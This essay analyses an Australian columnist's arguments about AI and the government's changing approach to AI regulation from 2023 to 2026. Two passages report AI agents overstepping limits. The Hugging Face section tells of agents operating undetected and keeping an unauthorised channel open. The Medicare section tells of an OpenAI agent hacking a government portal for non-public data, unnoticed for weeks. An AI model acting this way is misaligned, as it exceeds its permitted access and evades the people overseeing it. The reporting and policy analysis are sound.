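*Big Tech deploys Orwellian doublespeak to mask its democratic corrosion* (Lewis, October 2025) extended the argument from the workplace to politics. Lewis imagined three new products working together in an election: OpenAI's video generator Sora, a wearable companion called Friend, and Meta's use of chatbot conversations to target advertising. In his scenario, a campaign buys advertising inside a chatbot and sends the user personalised fake videos, which the user's artificial friend then backs up. Testing each product separately would not reveal this combined effect.

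Lewis wrote that if AI were a car or a new medicine, its makers would have to test it before letting it loose on the community. The comparison with medicines is stronger, though a drug regulator tests a product for a stated use, and people put a general-purpose model to thousands of uses that nobody has listed. The comparison with cars conflicts with the history Lewis gave five months later, in March 2026. *Without effective regulation of AI, society is facing a head-on collision* (Lewis, 2026) described cars killing thousands of people in their first decade while wealthy motorists lobbied against rules. Governments, manufacturers and drivers worked out their duties only as the deaths mounted, so the example of cars works better as a warning about acting late than as a model of testing first.

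Lewis's main example of citizens governing technology is Taiwan. He wrote that Audrey Tang, then digital minister, had convened citizen juries to set the ground rules for Uber. But the consultation took place in 2015, the year before Tang became a minister, and it ran largely online and was open to anyone. An open consultation attracts people who already care about the issue, so its participants are less likely to resemble the public than a jury chosen by lot. The consultation also addressed a fairly narrow question about how to license and insure a car service. Citizens could probably do as well with a question like whether schools may use AI to mark exams, but it is less clear what they could do about AI as a whole, or what would oblige a government to follow their advice.

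Lewis also cited the British academic Dan McQuillan, whose book *Resisting AI* argues for councils of workers and communities with a real say over AI in workplaces, schools and neighbourhoods. Lewis had made a similar suggestion in August, that the structures governing AI at work could grow into a voice for citizens.

In the March column, Lewis spread responsibility more widely, among those who make, deploy and use AI. He praised a new law in New South Wales that requires employers to be open about how they set rosters and allocate work, so that they cannot blame an algorithm when the workplace is unsafe. He said users should learn how AI works, treat it warily and vote for governments that take safety seriously, but insisted that he was not shifting responsibility to them. Still, this is the same advice to be mindful that he gave in *Webtopia*. The car comparison shows that this advice lacks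 enforcement, since drivers obey speed limits partly because the police fine them.

In April, Lewis (2026) announced in *Could AI write this column?* that he had become the first columnist certified by Proudly Human, a scheme launched by Australia's former chief scientist, Alan Finkel. Certified writers may use AI to check spelling and grammar or suggest ideas, but not to draft text. Lewis had spent a month trying Anthropic's Claude and conceded that it could make him "a little more productive" by finding holes in his logic. He decided he did not want the help because he saw working through the difficulty as the point of writing.

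Lewis wants every worker to have the right to say which parts of their job a machine may take over. He has that choice because he runs his own company, but a retail worker who refused to use a new rostering system would probably soon lose their job.

He also said that about two weeks before his monthly column is due, he frames some questions for the Essential Report, then checks that the first results suit his argument before finishing the piece. He was partly joking, and added that results that didn't fit made for the best columns. Even so, his thesis often comes before the data, which is a reason for caution when he presents a poll result as the public's verdict on AI.

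### From sharing the gains to slowing down

Lewis's aim changed more than his methods over ten months. In June 2025 he wanted AI to live up to its hype, with workers sharing the proceeds. By August he saw possible advantages in "stepping back", though he still presented the councils as a way to increase national wealth. In October he described the alliance of technology companies and government as "techno-fascism". On 3 April 2026 he wrote that the only viable course was "to do everything we can to slow the train down".

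His portrayal of the Luddites also changed. In June he presented them as workers bargaining over a new machine, and in April as people "breaking machines and threatening the power structures" behind them. He still asked for guardrails and red lines, but he now valued them because they would slow AI down. Councils designed to improve AI at work would not necessarily do that. If they earned workers' trust, as he had hoped in August, employers might adopt AI faster.

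His reasons were mostly political. He had come to doubt that continued economic and technological change would by itself make society fairer, and he feared that a populist party would benefit if AI wiped out jobs under a Labor government.

### Fear as advertising

Lewis divides the risks of AI into the possibility that a sentient machine takes over the world and the harm that technology companies are doing now through stolen work, lost jobs and tools built without regard for the people who use them.

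He may well be right that AI makers stress the first kind of danger to advertise their products, but the danger could still be real. A drug company can profit from fear of a real disease. Lewis's explanation also fits only people with something to sell. Donnelly, who agrees that AI executives have a lot of money at stake in their warnings, points to researchers who resigned and voiced the same fears. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said in September 2026 that the technology was advancing too quickly, they were asking for something close to what Lewis had wanted in April.

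His two kinds of risk have also begun to overlap. Donnelly describes an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents operated undetected and kept an unauthorised communication channel open for days. The agents didn't need to be sentient to do this. The attack was both a loss of control and a present harm by a careless company, and licensing would address both risks.

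### "Predictive text"

In April 2026 Lewis joked that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had at least "built a predictive text model" that could produce compelling summaries of what humanity had written. Developers do first train these models to predict the next piece of a text, but the description is a poor guide to what the models can do. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, which had no existing proof to summarise. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

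If AI is this capable, much of Lewis's case gets stronger, because it matters more who controls a powerful technology, but his bargain with employers gets weaker. He told them in August that most technology projects fail because they don't suit the way people work, that it was "madness" to think AI would be different, and that they therefore needed their workers' knowledge. The less employers need that knowledge, the less reason they have to consult workers for the sake of profit. Lewis would then have to base the case for councils on fairness, and on law that compels employers who see no benefit to themselves.

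### Productivity and job cuts

Lewis suspects that businesses say "productivity" when they mean cutting staff. He does not deny that AI can raise productivity, but in August he argued that the gain is "genuine" only when technology adds to what people can do. That is wrong by the ordinary measure, output per worker, which doubles when a call centre handles the same calls equally well with half the staff. Lewis's real objection is that the owners may keep the gain while the staff lose their jobs, and productivity figures do not measure how the gain is shared.

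Ministers have argued that AI can improve jobs. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2025), Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister for productivity, said it could help nurses and midwives interpret scans and track patient data, leaving them more time with patients. The nurses in Essential's study also welcomed help with administration. Rishworth later told a radio interviewer, according to a transcript from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, that the number of computer programmers had risen since ChatGPT came out. Jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI were still growing, though slightly more slowly. An editorial in the Australian Financial Review (2026) reported that Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, had found AI "far more likely to augment" people's work than to automate it fully.

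If employers had mainly been using AI to cut staff, those exposed occupations should have lost jobs by April 2026, and on these figures they had not. That counts against Lewis's suspicion, at least for the economy as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about the future. The head of the same agency expected automation and AI to eliminate more jobs than the 600,000 already forecast, according to Durkin (2026).

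Some employers have since given Lewis better examples. In November 2026 Qantas announced that it would cut and outsource 850 jobs as it sped up its use of AI, according to the ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, which also cites sackings at two banks, NAB and ANZ, and the design company Canva. The ACTU was campaigning for regulation, and AI does not necessarily replace the workers whose jobs are outsourced. Outsiders would need to know which tasks the software took over and which went to cheaper labour to judge a case like Qantas. The company has little reason to publish that information, but a worker council of the kind Lewis proposed would be entitled to ask for it.

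## His dispute with the Albanese government over AI rules

In January 2024 Anthony Albanese's Labor government concluded that Australia's laws did not deal adequately with the risks of AI. That September it proposed ten mandatory guardrails, which were legal duties for organisations that develop or use AI in high-risk settings. It dropped the plan in December 2025, and Lewis attacked the decision the following week. By November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare website, the government was promising binding rules again.

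### The mandatory guardrails

Ed Husic, then the industry and science minister, raised AI regulation in June 2023 with a discussion paper called *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. According to National Law Review's *Australian Government Contemplates Asimov's Omnibus* (2023), transparency was a key concern because outsiders can't easily tell how a system like ChatGPT reaches its answers. Essential asked its first questions about regulating AI that June.

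The government published its interim response on AI regulation on 17 January 2024. The law firm Mallesons reported in *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* that ministers intended to regulate rather than rely on voluntary commitments alone, but had not decided whether to amend existing laws or write a new one. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic said he was concerned with settings where harm could be difficult to reverse, and would leave most low-risk uses largely alone. The Guardian (2024) reported that his examples of uses needing stricter rules included self-driving cars and programs that assess job applications. The response also cited an estimate that AI and automation could add up to A$600 billion a year to the economy. Husic wanted people to trust AI enough to use it more, a goal Lewis did not fully share.

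Outside experts led the drafting of the proposals, which came out on 5 September 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the guardrails as preventative measures for developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Abbott (2024) explained in *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* that both groups would have to test their systems, keep them under human oversight and let people challenge automated decisions. They would also have to keep records and show that they complied, according to the Tech Council of Australia's *TCA Summary*. The other five duties covered accountability, risk management, data, telling people when AI was involved, and sharing information with other firms in the supply chain.

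Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that scores job applications and passes only the top fifth to a manager. The software has learned from the chain's past hiring to mark down anyone with a gap in their work history, which counts against women who have taken time off to raise children. Under the guardrails, the developer would have had to test for such faults, and the chain would have had to watch for them once the software was in use. The chain would also have had to tell applicants about the software, give someone the power to overrule it, and let applicants contest a rejection. An outside assessor could have checked the records.

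Without the guardrails, a woman whom the software rejects can still complain under discrimination law. But she would first have to suspect that software had made the decision and then work out why, and she can't learn either from a standard rejection email. The guardrails made companies responsible for looking for faults before anyone was harmed, whereas discrimination law mostly leaves that to the applicant afterwards.

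The government offered three ways to make the duties binding. It could amend existing laws one at a time, pass a framework law to tie those amendments together, or pass an AI act for the whole economy. Consultation lasted only four weeks, but the government had published 275 submissions by mid-October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024).

Per Capita, where Lewis convened a centre and sat on the board, supported the third option. In its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), it asked for an Australian AI act, an AI commissioner to enforce it across the economy, and a list of high-risk activities. A Senate committee reached much the same view the following month. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) recommended an act and a list that included general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.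 That would have extended the duties to the developers of those models, regardless of how their customers used them.

### The National AI Plan and the under-16s ban

Husic lost his ministry after the May 2025 election but kept arguing for an AI act. The new industry minister, Tim Ayres, released the National AI Plan on 2 December. The plan confirmed that Australia would not pass an AI act or make the 2024 guardrails mandatory, as the law firm MinterEllison explained in *Australia introduces a national AI plan*.

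The government replaced them with three things. Existing laws on privacy, consumer protection, work and online safety would continue to apply to AI, with each regulator responsible for its own field. A new AI Safety Institute, with about A$30 million in funding, would test models and advise the regulators. Businesses would also get voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly, which the supermarket in the example could ignore without penalty. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources said regulators would report any gaps in the law to the institute, and the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed.

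Lewis's reply appeared on 10 December, the day Australia's ban on social media for under-16s came into force. He called the two policies "inherently contradictory" because the government was taking one product away from children while welcoming "more powerful and untested" ones from the same industry, including deepfake apps and artificial companions. He also criticised the ban itself, writing that it left the platforms free to exploit everyone over 16 and made their algorithms something for teenagers to look forward to.

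Ministers could answer that both policies follow the same rule of legislating once a harm is clear. Parents and researchers had watched social media for well over a decade, while ChatGPT was three years old. That answer addresses the contradiction but not Lewis's underlying complaint that the rule guarantees a late response. He also dismissed the new institute as an "under-funded regulator", which overstates its role, since the government has said it will not be a regulator.

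In his most radical suggestion, Lewis asked whether AI was like nuclear energy, so dangerous that governments should confine it to specific uses instead of allowing it as a general-purpose tool. Australia already treats nuclear technology this way. It bans nuclear power stations but runs a reactor in Sydney that makes medical isotopes. For AI, the equivalent might be to let hospitals use approved software to read scans but keep general chatbots off the market.

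The nuclear comparison is useful because it reverses the usual presumption and forbids a use of AI until someone approves it. It fails on enforcement, because a reactor needs controlled material and a building that inspectors can visit, while people can copy software or use it over the internet from another country. Lewis also didn't say who would choose the permitted uses. His idea goes much further than the guardrails, which would not have restricted a low-risk chatbot. Bringing them back would have addressed his complaint about broken policy, but not his objection to AI uses being allowed by default.

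### The memorandum with Anthropic

In the week of 1 April 2026 the government did two things that Lewis would probably have disliked. It tabled its reply to the Senate committee, 16 months after the committee called for an AI act, and again chose to build on existing laws. It also signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, was visiting Canberra. Amodei also became the first to sign up to the government's new principles for data centres.

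The memorandum's aims, as Lewis quoted them, included "tracking frontier AI progress and promoting safety". He conceded that Amodei was "not the worst of the gods" and had been open about the dangers of his own products. But he objected to governing such companies through "non-binding MOUs", however decent the person signing them.

Australia had already learned from Meta's lapsed deals with news publishers that a company's good intentions can give way to commercial pressures. A memorandum gives the government no penalty to apply when that happens. SBS later reported that Anthropic had lobbied the government for clarity on copyright law in exchange for a $21.6 billion investment.

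Still, a voluntary agreement doesn't stop Parliament from passing a law later, and a new institute with a small budget could probably learn a lot from a cooperative developer. The memorandum is harmful only if ministers use it as a reason not to legislate. Lewis had grounds for thinking they might, given what they had just told the Senate.

### Ministers' reasons for relying on existing laws

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, gave the fullest defence of the policy in a speech that MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026) dates to early May. In *Australian's attitudes to AI, trust and regulation*, Charlton said the government had considered a central AI authority but decided it would duplicate the work of existing regulators. He argued that because AI was "embedded in every single part of our economy", every regulator had to treat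 it as a core responsibility rather than leave it to others. The institute would identify new risks, make clear which agency was responsible for each, and provide technical help. He said Parliament would act when real risks appeared, as it had on privacy and child safety.

This is a serious argument, because the agency that approves medical devices knows far more about diagnostic software than a general AI commissioner would. It is weaker for problems that belong to several agencies at once. The Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* called the reliance on old laws "a structural gamble", because Ayres had not explained how he would manage risks that cut across privacy, competition, employment and national security. Lewis similarly complained in his March column, *Without effective regulation of AI, society is facing a head-on collision*, that updating many laws was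 a "messy process".

Part of the disagreement is about a factual question, how many gaps the existing laws leave. Ministers could cite two reviews completed since the interim response. The Treasury had found that consumer law protects people who buy AI products as well as it protects anyone else. The health department had found that the laws it examined would probably need only minor changes. But the health reviewers also wrote in the Therapeutic Goods Administration's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) that where gaps did exist, economy-wide safeguards "such as the proposed mandatory AI guardrails" might help. Five months later the government abandoned the guardrails. Reviewing one sector at a time also makes it hard to find gaps between sectors.

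Lewis and the government also disagree about the size of the benefits. Lewis says ministers repeat "self-serving, industry-funded modelling", but the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, was more careful than that suggests. In an opinion piece, *Australia shouldn’t fear the AI revolution* (The Guardian, 2025), he cited an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, the economist Lewis also relies on, that AI could raise productivity by 0.7% over a decade. He added that some private estimates were up to 30 times higher, which would mean about 21%. If Acemoglu is right, spending a year or two writing rules would cost the country very little. Delay would cost much more if the highest estimates are right, but AI would probably also disrupt work more, which would increase the need for rules.

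The government relied on outdated evidence about jobs. Its reply to the Senate, the *Australian Government response* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), cited an analysis by Jobs and Skills Australia that put only 4% of the workforce in occupations highly exposed to automation and the largest effects on employment at least a decade away. The agency had based this on the abilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI first released in March 2023. By the time ministers used the finding to reassure the Senate, developers had been selling much more capable systems for some time.

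Better evidence would not settle the whole dispute, because it is partly a disagreement in values about who should carry the risk while AI's effects are still unclear. Chalmers wanted to regulate "as much as necessary" to protect people but "as little as possible" to encourage innovation. He pointed to Australia's place among the top five destinations for data centres, and he didn't want to lose that investment. Under his approach and Charlton's, some people will be harmed before a new law is passed, because ministers learn from those cases that they need one. Lewis would make companies show that a product is safe before they sell it, and would accept losing some of the benefits in the meantime.

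### The July standards

Albanese changed course in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, *AI in Australia's interests* (2026). He said the government had so far responded to AI "issue-by-issue, sector by sector" and now needed a national approach. He announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI, with a bill due in early 2027, and that day set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate them. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) described the speech as a shift from the National AI Plan.

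Albanese also drew a lesson from social media, much as Lewis had in December. He asked his audience to imagine the difference if the world had set limits on it a decade earlier, when people first grasped the risks, and said Australia had that opportunity with AI. This came close to accepting that waiting for proof of harm had been a mistake.

The rules Albanese described dealt mostly with data centres and artists' work. Large data centres would have to pay for new power supply, put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and use as little water as possible. Artists would keep control over whether AI companies could train on their work. Albanese argued that Australia could set the terms because AI needs land, energy and computing power. Those needs give the government influence over what companies build in Australia, but much less over a model that runs in California and is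 used by Australians through a browser.

Researchers at ADM+S, a national centre that studies automated decision-making, thought the government was still choosing softer standards over hard regulation such as the guardrails. Kimberlee Weatherall, who had served on the expert group behind the 2024 proposals, was not surprised by the change. She told Information Age, in *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, that voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot".

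Five days later ministers published a list of safety priorities that came closer to what Lewis had been asking for. They included privacy reform, safer use of AI at work, and a review of whether consumer law covers shops that use surveillance to set prices. The most important was a digital duty of care, which would make companies design their products to be safe and deal with likely harms in advance. Lewis had asked a parliamentary inquiry for something similar in 2022. But the government had committed to the duty before July, and Albanese was still talking about its design in his speech.

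None of this amounted to slowing AI down. Albanese said no government could "press pause" on AI, "nor would we want to". Lewis, who by then wanted to slow it down, disagreed both that a pause was impossible and that it was undesirable.

### The Medicare breach

When Albanese gave his speech, nobody in Canberra knew that an OpenAI agent had already broken into a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in Parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

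OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the message the next day. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute, which the government had created to watch for this kind of risk, learned of the incident about eight days after that.

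So the prime minister's office heard of the break-in about 92 days after it happened, and OpenAI accounts for 83 of those days. A law requiring prompt reports would have dealt with the 29 days or more in which the company knew and said nothing. It would have done little about the seven or eight weeks before that, when OpenAI apparently had not noticed what its agent had done. A regulator would need the power to make companies monitor running agents to address that earlier delay.

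In December, Lewis had attacked the government for getting "into bed with OpenAI", which a former employee had accused of putting products ahead of safety. The breach made his criticism look justified. It offers weaker support for the guardrails, because Husic had designed them for high-risk settings such as hiring, and nobody in Australia had deployed this agent. If Parliament had followed the Senate committee and listed general-purpose models, the testing duty might have covered OpenAI, though the government would have struggled to enforce it on an American company's unreleased system.

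### A regulator after all

Albanese at first stressed the need for global safeguards, Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. On 10 November he announced a national AI safety regulator. Charlton had argued six months earlier that Australia didn't need one. *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (The Queenslander, 2026) reported that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, including a requirement that AI companies report cyber incidents.

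The regulator could penalise companies that breach mandatory safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would do the checks. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the reviewers also suggested a new crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply to a developer that takes no reasonable steps to stop its model doing harm. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models.

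The government has therefore committed to binding rules again. The legislation won't reach Parliament until 2027, and ministers have changed their minds twice in three years. If the bill passes as described, Australia will have something like the commissioner Per Capita asked for in 2024, but with a narrower role. Per Capita wanted a regulator for the whole economy, whereas the November announcement was about the companies that develop AI and offered much less to people whose employer, bank or landlord uses it on them.

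The woman whose job application was rejected by the supermarket's software would still get little help. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations it covers to state in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions they largely automate and what personal information they use. If she reads the policy, she should at least learn that software was involved. She will have no new right to ask how the software reached its decision about her, though in April the government was still considering one.
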